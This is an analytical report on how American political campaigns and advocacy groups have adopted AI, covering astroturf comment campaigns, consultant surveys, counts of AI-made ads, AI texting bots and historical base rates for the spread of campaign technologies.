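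A smaller case in the San Francisco Bay Area has firmer evidence of false names. At least 85 emails opposing a rule on gas water heaters came through Speak4, another company that advertises AI tools, and ten of the people named as senders said they had not sent them. Sierra Club (2026), which supports the rule, attributed the campaign to the Common Sense Coalition, a group backed by the Bay Area Council, a business association. The regulator's staff later recommended delaying the rule by a year.

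*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) found that Chevron had paid the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Takemura dates the emails to 2025, so the later payment doesn't show that Chevron paid for them. Chevron did not comment. A council spokesman wouldn't say what the money was for, but said the council preferred incentives to mandates.

In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named on them had not written. CiviClick was involved there as well. California lawmakers have asked the state's attorney general to investigate both of the campaigns in their state, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). (Astroturf is fake grassroots support.)

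Klink hired a vendor that guaranteed a certain number of letters, so he didn't need to retrain his staff or found a new kind of organization. Hiring a vendor can be much faster than doing either, and it may be how many older groups first use AI in public campaigns.

In September 2026 the FCC asked for comments on a petition from Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, to permit political robocalls to cellphones without prior consent, including calls with AI voices. The petition is evidence that at least one large group wants the option of making such calls, but not that it has made any. *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026), written for an organization that opposes the petition, argued that the change could spread deepfakes of familiar voices. The same month, Techdirt, which opposes a $111 billion media merger involving Paramount, reported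 in *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026) that a fake consumer group was using AI to make the merger appear to have public support.

### Why the data are thinner than for campaigns

The few cases above can't show what share of advocacy groups use AI. They came to light because opponents, reporters or officials went looking, mostly in fights over energy. A group that uses a chatbot to summarize a 400-page rule or draft a letter to a senator leaves no public trace. Researchers could list every House candidate and check for a website, but nobody keeps an equally complete list of advocacy groups. The 2026 survey of political consultants doesn't provide the share either, since consulting firms and membership organizations differ in staff and money.

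Even the reported number of comments can be wrong. In the summer of 2026, many news outlets reported that 500,000 people had commented on a White House proposal to change the rules for federal grants, a figure that was almost certainly wrong, according to *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026). Anyone uploading a file to regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, and the site added that number to the total. To demonstrate this, the researchers uploaded a file to an unrelated notice that had 310 comments and said it represented 999,999 people. The next day, the count passed a million. The government has since closed the loophole.

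A newer problem for analysts who read the posted comments is that AI can disguise form letters. Tech Policy Press classed only 16 percent of about 51,000 comments on the same proposal as form letters, from 210 campaigns, and concluded that the opposition was overwhelmingly grassroots. That may well be right, but form letters are usually identified by their shared wording, and a group that uses software to reword each letter could make an organized campaign look like thousands of individuals. As more groups use AI this way, the measured share of form letters could fall while organized campaigns grow.

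It is also a mistake to assume that AI is behind every false comment, since anyone can type another person's name into a form without it. In July 2026, somebody filed a comment supporting a project's emissions permits in the name of a city councilor, who disowned it the same day in *City Councilor Tammy Fiebelkorn Statement on Falsely Attributed Comments* (Fiebelkorn, 2026).

Some agencies are considering ways to screen out AI-written comments, according to a Bloomberg story quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). The South Coast district is considering a secure portal for comments. Checking identities would have caught most of the 2017 fakes, but it would not stop a chatbot-written letter that a real resident agreed to sign, and it isn't obvious that an agency should reject such a letter.

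## How far AI use has got in campaigns, 2023 to 2026

By March 2026, most of the American political consultants who answered their trade association's survey were using AI every day. Yet the AI-made ads that researchers found in the 2026 election cycle accounted for less than 3 percent of political ad spending. Both can be true because consultants use AI mainly for internal work that voters don't see, such as research, drafting, data analysis and scheduling. Voter-facing use means AI in material that reaches the public, such as ads, images, calls and text conversations. Outsiders can count ads and read websites, but they mostly have to ask the people doing the work about internal use.

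### What consultants do with AI

The AAPC has surveyed its members about AI twice, both times online. It interviewed 200 people between April 22 and May 4, 2025, and 213 between March 7 and 15, 2026. Each time it asked how often they personally used AI tools for work.

| Answer | Spring 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI several times a day | 23% | 48% |
| Use AI at least daily | 34% | 57% |
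| Use AI at least weekly | 59% | 83% |
| Democrats using AI at least daily | 28% | 49% |
| Republicans using AI at least daily | 44% | 64% |
| Find AI very effective in their work | 24% | 35% |

Each survey has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so chance can't explain a 23-point rise in daily use. All of the rise came from people using AI several times a day, whose share doubled. The share using it once a day fell from 11 to 8 percent.

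Republican consultants led Democratic consultants in AI use by 16 points in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The 2026 survey had fewer than 100 consultants from each party, so chance alone could almost explain a gap that size in one year, but it is unlikely to explain similar gaps in both years.

Margins of error do not account for bias in who chooses to answer. Consultants who like AI were probably more willing to answer a survey about it, and Microsoft, which sells AI tools, sponsored the 2025 survey. If enthusiasts were overrepresented to the same degree both times, the true shares are lower but the rise is still real. The surveys also provide little information about campaigns that hire no consultants, including many for local office.

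In its 2025 survey, the AAPC found that 86 percent of consultants had tried AI for campaign work. Most of the rest said they didn't know how to use it or weren't comfortable with it.

In 2026, 38 percent of consultants surveyed named drafting proposals, presentations and internal client documents among the most valuable ways AI had helped them, and 37 percent named summarizing or analyzing research, news and transcripts, up from 24 percent a year earlier. Fewer chose voter-facing tasks. In either year, no more than 26 percent chose writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals, and no more than 16 percent chose making videos, graphics or ad copy. The question was about value rather than frequency, so some consultants may often make AI graphics without finding them especially useful.

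Consultants mostly used the same products as everyone else. In 2026, 74 percent used ChatGPT, 51 percent used Gemini and 42 percent used Claude, up from 10 percent for Claude in 2025. Only 9 percent used an AI tool built for politics, down from 12 percent in 2025. Consultants did not have to wait for a political vendor to offer a tool, which supports measuring AI adoption from the date a tool goes on general sale.

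More demanding uses were less common. Three quarters of consultants used AI for standalone tasks, such as asking a chatbot a question, and 43 percent used it daily across several tasks. Thirty-one percent used custom-built tools or automated workflows, and 11 percent said AI was a core part of the services they sold. Thirty-eight percent had tried AI agents, but only 13 percent actively used them in their work.

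Firm size made no clear difference to whether consultants had tried an agent. Forty-nine percent had at firms with more than 25 employees, compared with 37 percent at mid-sized firms and 33 percent at firms of five or fewer, but with about 60 people in the first group and 80 in the last, chance could produce that gap. Size did affect what firms bought. At the smallest firms, 76 percent of consultants reported individual subscriptions, while the largest firms more often had company-wide tools. In March 2026, 72 percent of consultants at the largest firms expected to use AI significantly more than in the 2024 cycle, compared with 44 percent at the smallest.

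Of the political consultants asked, 44 percent said their industry was behind others in adopting AI, and 5 percent said it was ahead.

### The slow start in 2024

Accounts from 2024 describe much less use. In Campaigns & Elections' *Why This Wasn’t an AI Election for Campaigns*, the Democratic fundraiser Mike Nellis, who had launched Quiller, an AI tool for fundraising emails, the year before, rated AI's overall impact on the election at "a two or a three out of 10". Nellis had a commercial reason to say, as he did, that Quiller saved clients a lot of time and helped them raise a lot of money. His low estimate of the industry's uptake is more believable, because a vendor gains little by saying that hardly anyone wants this kind of product.

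Nellis said people were afraid of the technology, and by the time they understood it they were too far into the campaign to change how they worked. Firms that bill clients for a copywriter's hours also had reason to worry about a tool that reduces those hours. Higher Ground Labs' *AI Edition*, a report on 2024 from an investor in progressive political technology, described campaigns as still experimenting. Few organizations had internal policies on AI, and AI-generated content had performed as well as human work about half the time.

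Consultants in the 2025 survey saw a somewhat larger role for AI in the 2024 elections. Fifty-two percent said it had played a significant or moderate role, but only 9 percent called the role very significant. The survey took place about six months after the election, so some of the weekly users it found may have started using AI too late to help a 2024 candidate.

### Payments to AI vendors

Campaigns must report their spending, and these reports offer a partial check on survey answers. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, looked for AI payments in reports filed with the Federal Election Commission and with agencies in California, Colorado, Massachusetts and Washington. They matched these payments to their own list of candidates from 2023 to 2025 and found 129 who had reported paying for AI tools and whose campaign material they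 could examine.

The most common vendors were Prompt.io (18 candidates), Calltime AI (17), Grammarly (16), Otter AI (15) and OpenAI (14). Most of these companies help with outreach or logistics. Grammarly corrected writing long before ChatGPT existed, so a payment to it doesn't prove that a campaign used generative AI. Only four candidates had paid for tools such as Midjourney that produce images or similar content.

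Political spending on AI in Texas ranged from software subscriptions costing less than $200 to six-figure payments by super PACs, according to The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, and Super PACs*.

These records probably miss most AI use. A campaign that uses a free chatbot has nothing to report, and one that hires a consultant with a ChatGPT subscription reports only the consultant. In the 2026 survey, 82 percent of consultants said their firms paid for AI tools. The figure of 129 counts only candidates who reported buying AI directly, in a limited set of records, so dividing it by the number of candidates in the country would not give an adoption rate.

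### AI-made ads

The Wesleyan Media Project's counts are the best evidence on AI in paid advertising. They cover ads on broadcast television, internet-connected television and digital platforms, with spending estimates from AdImpact, which tracks political ads. The estimates cover what sponsors paid to show the ads, not to make them. An ad counts in full even if AI made only a small part of it. Rogelberg's example is a handshake that would otherwise have come from stock footage.

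The first count is in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). The October figures come from *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) and from Rogelberg.

| Count in 2026 | Ads found | Spent showing them | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
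| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | Not given | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | 31% |
| To October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 88% | 27% |

The May figure for Republicans includes other conservative sponsors. In the October count, Republicans paid for 81 percent of the ads, Democrats for 12 percent, and independents and issue groups for the rest. After the election, Deck put the total at $187 million and said that 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. That share is surprisingly high, because raising it from 81 to 90 percent in a month would have taken about 200 more ads, all of them Republican. The 90 percent may be a share of spending, which would fit the Republicans' 88 percent share of spending in October.

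AI ads became more common during 2026. Of the 33 ads in the first count, 20 had appeared since the beginning of April. But some of the increase from 33 ads to 164 reflects a wider search. In May the researchers had only just begun checking ads for signs of AI themselves, and they were watching mainly for deepfakes. By September the Wesleyan Media Project was looking for any visuals that seemed to come from AI.

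The same problem affects the comparison with 2024 more seriously. The project detected less than $50,000 in spending on AI-made ads in that cycle. When it published the May count, it described its tracking as a new line of analysis, so there was no comparable search in 2024. A more thorough search might have found several times as much, but matching 2026 would have required thousands of times as much.

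The share of ads with an AI disclaimer dropped from 48 to 27 percent in under five months. Sponsors may have become less willing to label their ads, but a change in how the project found ads could also have lowered the share. One of its original methods was searching for disclaimers, which finds labeled ads. As staff began to spot AI visuals by eye, they would have added more unlabeled ads even if sponsors hadn't changed their behavior. The evidence that disclosure is low is stronger than the evidence that it is falling. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attributed the missing labels to a patchwork of state laws. Thirty states require some kind of disclaimer, according to Greenwood.

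The project acknowledges that these totals are undercounts. Franz, who co-directs it, said it misses subtler uses of AI but catches obvious fabrications, such as an ad in the Maine governor's race that showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

Even so, AI ads were a small part of political advertising. In late May they accounted for about 1 percent of the nearly $2 billion spent on races for Congress and governor. By early September their share was a little under 3 percent, based on the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026), which put total spending at almost $3 billion through August 9. That share is slightly too high because the AI count ran a few weeks later than the total. In October the share was about 2 percent of the $7 billion the Wesleyan Media Project reported, which is slightly too low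 because that total ran two weeks later than the AI count. The post-election figure of $187 million is also less than 3 percent of all spending.

These shares suggest that AI advertising grew faster than political advertising overall until late summer, then at about the same pace. A large part of the autumn jump in spending was the normal rush before an election. Even if the researchers found only a fifth of the money spent on AI ads, those ads would have made up less than 15 percent of the total.

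Sponsors spent an average of about $620,000 on each ad in the October count, so most of them were well funded. The counts provide very little information about candidates such as one for the state legislature who uses AI to make a short video and posts it for free.

### Websites, posts and emails

Gueorguieva and colleagues studied smaller campaigns as well as large ones. Their list has 12,977 candidates for Congress, governor, state attorney general, state legislatures and mayor between 2023 and 2025, nearly all of them finalists in general elections. They found website text for 6,511 of the candidates, images on X for 1,906, text on X for 696 and emails for only 289.

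The researchers ran the text through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and counted a sample as AI if Pangram labeled it AI or mixed. For images, they used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

| Material | Samples | Share flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Website text | 12,206 | 7.5% |
| Text on X | 15,714 | 8.2% |
| Emails | 2,076 | 3.7% |
| All text | 29,996 | 7.6% |
| Images on X | 104,098 | 6.1% |

Most of the study's images came from X, so the overall share flagged is also 6.1 percent. The other 464 images came from websites, and 10.5 percent of them were flagged, but these came only from candidates whose text had already looked like AI.

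The figures for text are more reliable. Independent evaluations have found that the detector, Pangram, rarely mistakes human writing for AI. It works best on texts of more than 100 words written in complete sentences, so it suits websites and emails better than posts. The researchers had to exclude the shortest texts, including many ordinary posts on X. Pangram can also miss AI text that a person has edited.

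The image result is much weaker. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 340 images from an earlier study of X, which had labeled half of them as AI and half as genuine. The model missed about a third of the AI images (16.5 percent of the whole set) and wrongly flagged about one in ten genuine ones (5.2 percent of the whole set).

At that error rate, the model would have flagged about 10 percent of campaign images even if no campaign had used AI. It flagged 6.1 percent, so its false alarm rate must have been lower on campaign images than in the test. Some of the apparent errors in the test may have been mistakes in the earlier study's labels. But nobody knows how many of the flagged images are false alarms. The researchers describe their measures as a lower bound on AI use, which is reasonable for text but doesn't follow for images.

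To compare candidates, they gave each one a score from 0 to 1. It averages the detector's mean score for the candidate's text, in which longer samples count for more, with the share of the candidate's images that were flagged. The two parts are weighted by the number of text samples and images. A hypothetical candidate with 20 text samples averaging 0.05 and 80 images, eight of them flagged, would score 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.10, or 0.09.

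About 97 percent of the candidates who could be measured scored above zero, but Pangram almost never gives text a score of exactly zero. The scores indicate how much AI-like material a candidate put out, and can't be used to work out what share of candidates used AI.

#### When the rise came

Average scores for candidates for the lower chambers of state legislatures barely changed between 2023 and 2024, then rose from 0.057 to 0.076 in 2025. For upper chambers, the average more than doubled in 2024, from 0.024 to 0.055, and reached 0.089 in 2025, though only the 2025 increase was statistically significant. Scores for mayoral candidates doubled from about 0.03 to 0.06 in 2024 and then leveled off.

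The largest increase was for the US House, from 0.062 in 2024 to 0.135 in 2025, but the 2025 average covers at most 12 candidates in six special elections. The state legislative figures also compare different places, since 44 states held regular legislative elections in 2024 and only two did in 2025. Website text is hard to date too. If a 2023 candidate later rewrote their site with a chatbot, that would raise the 2023 score and hide some of the growth. A rise in 2025 would match what consultants reported in the surveys, but this study alone can't establish when the rise happened.

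The study also ends before the 2026 campaign and leaves out video, so it overlaps very little with the Wesleyan counts.

#### Incumbents, parties and money

Incumbents scored about 20 percent lower than challengers after the researchers allowed for party, funding, office and state law. Challengers also adopted Facebook earlier, once Gulati and Williams allowed for differences in money. However, the gap for AI is only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, and some of it may exist because incumbents can reuse text written before ChatGPT.

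A candidate with about $238,000 in funding scored only 4 percent higher than one with about $20,000, whereas funding had strongly predicted who adopted Facebook.

The gap between the parties depends heavily on the kind of use. Republicans bought roughly seven AI-made ads for every one Democrats bought, and Republican consultants were about a third more likely than Democratic ones to use AI daily. In candidates' own text and images the parties were almost level, with Republicans scoring about 5 percent higher.

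#### State laws and disclosure

Between 2019 and 2025, 26 states passed laws that prohibited certain AI-made election content or required campaigns to label it. Most of these laws apply only to deceptive material, so they give candidates little reason to stop using chatbots for routine text such as a web page about road repairs.

Gueorguieva and colleagues compared candidates within the same state before and after its law took effect, adjusting for year-to-year changes that affected every state. They found no overall difference in the amount of AI content, and the estimated effects for state and city candidates were also indistinguishable from zero. Federal candidates covered by a law used less AI content, but the researchers caution that this doesn't prove the law was the cause.

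There is good reason to doubt the federal result, because nearly all the federal candidates in the study ran in November 2024 and the comparison over time therefore depends on a handful of special elections. In the study's other main analysis, candidates in states with a disclosure law scored about 6 percent higher than candidates in states with no law, and those in states with a prohibition scored about 15 percent higher. Together, the results do not clearly show that state laws had reduced the use of AI by 2025.

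Campaigns almost never told voters they had used AI. The researchers searched all the website text and found one site with a notice saying so. They also checked 505 posts on X with images the model had flagged, and found no label from the candidate or the platform. Some of those images were probably genuine and needed no label, but false alarms are unlikely to account for all 505.

These detection methods miss much of the AI use in campaigns. About half of the 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools had no content that either detector flagged. Many had bought software for logistics or outreach, which leaves no trace on a website.

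### Calls and text conversations

Chatbots that talk with voters are newer than machine-made ads, and so far there are only individual cases. Swenson, in *Congressional candidate’s voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment*, reported on the first AI phone canvasser, Ashley, which the start-up Civox built and which began calling voters in 2023. The campaign of Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for the House in Pennsylvania, was the first to try it. Ashley could hold a two-way conversation. In a test it described Daniels's positions clearly and accurately but gave false information when the conversation went off topic.

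AI phone calls soon became legally risky. In early 2024, New Hampshire voters received a robocall in an AI voice resembling President Joe Biden's. Within days, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls (Tuquero 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*). In September 2026, Club for Growth was still asking the agency to let political groups make such calls without prior consent. The legal risk may be one reason the vendors that attracted attention in 2026 used text messages.

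One of them, Convos, sends out mass texts and has a chatbot answer the voters who reply. The chatbot draws on the candidate's website, past remarks and favorite talking points, according to Deseret News (2026), and voters can text the same number again at any time during the campaign. Another company, Akillion, told NPR that many of its clients were running for office (*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). Such bots also record what each voter wants, and campaigns can use these records to shape later messages.

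By late October, a growing number of campaigns were experimenting with AI texting, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). One of the candidates using it was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia. Parsi described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to restrict new data centers. He said using chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of the campaign. His example suggests that dislike of AI doesn't always stop a candidate from using it, particularly one with few volunteers and little chance of winning.

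CBS News reported that these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, but that capacity doesn't show how many voters replied or how long they kept talking. Many people already ignore political texts. In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, a start-up said that some people were reluctant to talk with an AI, while others replied more readily and had longer conversations when they knew it was one. The evidence was anecdotal and came from a company selling the product.

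Nobody has published a count of campaigns that used AI to call or text voters. Eighteen candidates paid the outreach company Prompt.io, but those payments don't show whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages.

### Where each use stands

| Use | Group observed | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| AI for internal work | Political consultants | Majority use by spring 2025, and routine use by a majority |
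| Agents, custom tools and automated workflows | Political consultants | Past first use by March 2026, with regular users in a minority |
| AI in paid ads | Candidates and outside groups | Past first use, but majority use not shown by November 2026 |
| AI in websites, posts and emails | General election candidates | Past first use, but majority use not shown by 2025 |
| AI phone and text conversations | Candidates' campaigns | First use in 2023, still mainly trials in October 2026 |

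The first row counts weekly use as routine, a level that 59 percent of consultants had reached by spring 2025. Counting only daily use moves the date to March 2026. The result applies to consultants, not campaigns, although a campaign that hires one of these consultants will often be using AI indirectly.

At most, roughly 22 percent of major-party nominees for Congress and governor in 2026 ran an ad that researchers identified as using AI. The parties nominated about 1,000 candidates, and the October count included 220 such ads, so the share would reach 22 percent only if each ad came from a different nominee. The real share was lower, since some sponsors were outside groups and some probably made several ads. The share of campaigns that used AI somewhere in making an ad, for instance to draft the script, could be far higher.

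Skilled use is the hardest level to judge. The 31 percent of consultants with custom tools or automated workflows are the most likely to have reached it, but having a tool doesn't prove skilled use. Campaigns, for example, have had voter data without using it well. Spending on AI ads doesn't prove skill either.

All of these measurements are American. Schneier on Security's *AI and Voter Engagement* recommends looking at examples from around the world as well as the 2026 midterms. Foreign examples can show that a campaign has tried a technique, but without counts like those above, they can't show how many others have adopted it.

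## From past timelines to a base rate, and how AI compares

A little over three years after ChatGPT's release, most of the consultants surveyed were using AI every day. Whether that is fast depends on how long older tools took to catch on, and a forecaster has to make several debatable choices to compare them.

### The lags in one table

Eight older tools are dated well enough to estimate a base rate for widespread use. Each lag starts when campaigns could get a working version of the tool, except for radio and television, where it starts when a quarter of households had a set. The lag ends at majority use if researchers counted the users. Nobody counted the candidates who used radio, television, direct mail or mass texting, so for those tools the lag ends when national campaigns first used them heavily. These four lags probably understate how long ordinary campaigns took.

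The last three rows cover skilled use outside the best-funded campaigns, which is a much harder standard.

| Tool | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | About 1927, a quarter of households | 1928, heavy national use | 1 |
| Television | About 1951, a quarter of households | 1952, heavy national use | 1 |
| Facebook | 2006, profiles for candidates | 2008, most House candidates | 2 |
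| Texting strangers | 2016 or earlier, volunteer platforms | 2020, heavy national use | 4 or more |
| Twitter | 2006, public launch | 2010 to 2012, most members of Congress | 4 to 5 |
| Websites | 1994, first campaign site | 2000 to 2004, most House candidates | 6 to 10 |
| Direct mail | 1946, a vendor sells it to causes | 1962 to 1964, heavy national use | 16 to 18 |
| Polling | 1946, first poll for a House candidate | About 2000, most House candidates | About 54 |
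| Voter data (skilled use) | 2004, Bush campaign | 2014 at the earliest, House Democrats | 10 or more |
| Field experiments (skilled use) | 1998, New Haven | Still rare after 2008 | More than 10 |
| Online A/B tests (skilled use) | 2007, Obama campaign | Not by 2014, congressional campaigns | More than 6 |

The end date for Twitter comes partly from the Congressional Research Service's *Social Media in Congress*, which reports that 78.7 percent of members had official accounts by January 2012. An earlier count of the House, in May 2010, found 42 percent.

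For the first eight tools, the median lag is between 4 and 4.5 years, halfway between the lags for texting and Twitter. The average is about 11 years, but polling and direct mail account for most of that, so it describes none of the tools well. The lags range from 1 to 54 years, and the middle four run from 2 to 10. If a forecaster knows only that a new tool will eventually catch on, four years is a sensible first guess, and anything from two to ten years would be unsurprising.

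The median depends on the starting dates used. Counting radio and television from their commercial release, in 1922 and 1941, raises it to between 6 and 8 years. Campaign texting also began earlier than its usual dates suggest. According to Pew Research Center, Rod Blagojevich used text messages, along with email and the web, to turn out voters in the 2002 Democratic primary for governor of Illinois. Counting from 2002 makes the texting lag 18 years and the median between 5 and 7.5 years.

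Measuring television's lag from 1948 would lengthen it from one year to four but would not change the median. President Harry Truman broadcast a political ad on television that year, according to Roosevelt House's *1952 Republicans Return to Power*, but so few households had a set then that 1948 would be a strange starting point.

For skilled use, all three lags are minimums, so the median is at least ten years.

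### How fast use climbs

A lag gives the time to a single level of use. To describe how steeply use rises, forecasters often fit the logistic curve, the simplest formula for an S-curve:

p(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here p(t) is the share of organizations using the tool at time t, t0 is the date when half of them use it, and k is the steepness. Two observations are enough to find k. First, convert each share into log-odds, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns the S-curve into a straight line with slope k. Then:

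k = (L2 − L1)/(t2 − t1)

Going from 10 to 90 percent always means a rise of 4.39 in log-odds, so that climb takes 4.39/k years.

#### Senate websites

Glaser reported that 55 percent of Senate candidates had websites in 2002 and 97 percent in 2006. The log-odds are 0.20 and 3.48, so the logistic growth rate k is 3.28/4, or about 0.82 a year. At that rate, adoption takes about 5.4 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

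This result is sensitive to small differences in the share, because near the top of the curve they produce large differences in log-odds. The Bivings Group (2006), which did the counting, gave 96 percent in its own summary, and that one-point difference lengthens the climb to 5.9 years.

The 2002 figure is a bigger problem. Extended back to 1998, the curve puts only 4 percent of Senate candidates online, but the count cited by Druckman and colleagues for that year was 72 percent. By 2000 the Republicans' Senate campaign committee was requiring all its nominees to have websites, according to Nextgov's *The new soap box* (2000). If that rule still applied in 2002, Republicans with websites would have made up about half of the major-party candidates, so the 2002 figure would leave hardly any Democrats with a site.

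A likely explanation is that the 2002 count covered different people. IT World Canada's *Low-tech campaigning* (2002) describes that year's Bivings report as a study of campaign committees for incumbents in both chambers, 42 percent of which had no web presence. If the 55 percent also refers to incumbents, the calculation compares two different groups.

The better counts don't fit a logistic curve either. The share of Senate candidates with websites rose from almost zero to 72 percent in the four years to 1998, then took another six years to gain 20 points. Fitting the curve to the second period alone gives an implausibly slow climb of 17.6 years.

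#### Daily AI use

The AAPC found that 34 percent of consultants used AI at least daily in spring 2025 and 57 percent did in March 2026. The midpoints of the two surveys are 0.87 years apart. The log-odds rose from −0.66 to 0.28, so the logistic growth rate k is about 1.1 per year. At this rate, the share of consultants using AI at least daily takes about 4 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

Extrapolating this curve puts daily AI use among consultants at about 4 percent on the day ChatGPT came out and 73 percent by the November 2026 election. The 4 percent figure is probably too high, but it isn't absurd, because some AI tools already existed.

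The surveys' margins of error were 6.9 and 6.7 points. The climb would take ten years if the true shares were 40.9 and 50.3 percent, and two and a half years if they were 27.1 and 63.7 percent. Either result would require both surveys to miss by their full margin in opposite directions. Treating the two errors as independent gives a more reasonable range of 2.8 to 7 years for the climb, and 61 to 82 percent for the share in November 2026. Neither range accounts for the possibility that AI enthusiasts were more willing to respond.

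Two observations also can't show where the curve will level off. If a fifth of consultants will never use AI daily, k rises to about 1.4, but daily use levels off at 80 percent instead of 100. The prediction for November 2026 barely changes, at 69 percent. By 2030, though, the two curves would be almost 20 points apart.

#### The speeds compared

| Tool and group | First count | Second count | k per year | Years from 10% to 90% | Counts from |
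|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, House candidates | 13% (2006) | 72.4% (2008) | 1.43 | 3.1 | Williams and Gulati |
| AI at least weekly, consultants | 59% (2025) | 83% (2026) | 1.41 | 3.1 | AAPC |
| AI at least daily, consultants | 34% (2025) | 57% (2026) | 1.09 | 4.0 | AAPC |
| Websites, Senate candidates | 55% (2002) | 97% (2006) | 0.82 | 5.4 | Glaser |
| Twitter, members of Congress | 38% (2009) | 78.7% (2012) | 0.77 | 5.7 | Congressional Research Service |
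| Websites, House candidates | 35% (1998) | 81% (2004) | 0.34 | 12.7 | Druckman and colleagues |

The Twitter row depends on which first count is right. The Congressional Research Service counted 166 representatives with accounts in September 2009, but Williams and Gulati found only about 144 four months later. Starting from the Williams and Gulati count shortens the climb to 4.4 years.

On these figures, AI spread among consultants about as fast as Facebook spread among House candidates. But consultants have more reason to learn a new tool than first-time candidates do, because they stay in business between elections and sell their skills to clients. We also can't infer the share of campaigns that use AI from the share of consultants who do. If a campaign hires three consultants and each has a 57 percent chance of using AI daily, independently of the others, the chance that at least one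 does is 92 percent. A campaign that hires none may not be using AI at all.

### Eight cases are very few

If the eight tools were a random draw from all the campaign tools that ever caught on, each would have an even chance of being faster or slower than the true median. The true median would then lie between the second-shortest lag (1 year) and the second-longest (16 to 18 years) about 93 percent of the time. The base rate is therefore imprecise even on the generous assumption that the draw was random.

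The median stays between 4 and 5 years no matter which single tool is dropped. Even a vague base rate has some use, because it makes "by next spring" and "not for a generation" both poor first guesses for a tool that campaigns have just begun to buy.

### Tools that never spread

All eight tools in the first part of the table succeeded, which is why people recorded their dates. The list is therefore subject to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted.

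MySpace is the best example of a tool this leaves out. In 2006 the historian Allan Lichtman, who was running for the Senate, had 3,288 MySpace "friends" and had made the site central to his campaign. Time's *Finding Campaign Space on MySpace* predicted that both MySpace and Facebook would play a growing role that November and a bigger one by 2008. It was right about Facebook, which became the most visited social network in May 2009. A forecaster in 2006 would have been right to bet on social networks in general, but not on MySpace, the market leader.

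Other tools never caught on or lost users. In 2015, 5.2 percent of representatives had accounts on Google+, Google's rival to Facebook, and by 2018 only 2.3 percent did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Media Adoption by Members of Congress* (2018). The share with accounts on the photo-sharing site Flickr fell from 43 to 23 percent over the same period. A logistic curve with a positive k can only rise, so anyone who had fitted one to Flickr's early growth would have predicted further growth.

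Some tools look like failures before they become common. The Pew Research Center account of the 2002 campaigns called online advertising "stuck in neutral" and blamed, among other things, the lack of clear prices and buying procedures. A list of failed tools drawn up that year would have included online ads, which are now an ordinary part of campaigning.

A base rate therefore needs two numbers, the chance that a tool catches on at all and the time it takes if it does. Social media in Congress gives a rough figure of 0.5 for the first, because by 2015 more than half of members had adopted three of six platforms (Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, but not Flickr, Instagram or Google+). For the second, five of the eight successful tools in the table, or 0.625, had lags of about five years or less. Multiplying the two gives about a 31 percent chance that a new tool will reach majority use within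 five years.

The estimate could be too high or too low, because Instagram was still young in 2015 and researchers never counted the platforms that almost nobody joined. This correction is still needed for AI phone canvassers and texting bots, but not for consultants' use of chatbots, which has already passed the halfway mark.

### Elections come every two years

Researchers usually count candidates only in election years. More than half of House candidates may have been on Facebook well before the October 2008 count, so the true lag could be shorter than the recorded two years. An error of a year matters a great deal for the fastest tools, though hardly at all for direct mail.

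The two-year gap also makes it hard to compare candidates' lags with AI's, which the AAPC could measure in any month. The simplest remedy is to round AI's lag to elections too. Most consultants were using AI weekly by spring 2025, so the first election by which a majority had adopted it was either 2024 or 2026, two or four years after the midterms that preceded ChatGPT's release. On that coarser scale, AI's lag could match either Facebook's or Twitter's.

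### Which older tools does AI resemble?

Splitting the eight tools into two groups gives two different base rates. Radio, television, websites, Facebook and Twitter were new media that voters also had to adopt, and their median lag is 2 years. Campaigns used direct mail, polling and mass texting to produce messages, send them or find out what voters thought through channels voters already used, and the median lag for these tools is 16 to 18 years.

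AI for internal work clearly belongs in the second group, but consultants adopted it as fast as the technologies in the first. Even a careful forecast made in 2022 from the history of direct mail would have put adoption more than a decade too late.

Some researchers compare AI with office software instead, treating campaigns as workplaces that adopt it a little later than others. The Social Science Research Council reported that generative AI use surged in business in 2024, particularly in marketing and sales, while people in its study still described political use as nascent. This view fits the AAPC's finding that consultants value AI mainly for internal work. The closest campaign precedent may be staff looking things up on the web, but nobody recorded when most campaigns began doing that, so the table has no lag for the best reference class for chatbots.

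Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?*, prefer to compare AI with social media in 2008, when Barack Obama's campaign used it very effectively. They thought no candidate had yet used AI as well. The comparison works well for speed, but Obama's campaign is an example of skilled use that others were slow to match. The Bivings Group (2008) found no Senate campaign site that year with a built-in social network like Obama's. Similarly, a brilliant AI campaign in 2028 would not mean that ordinary campaigns would soon do the same.

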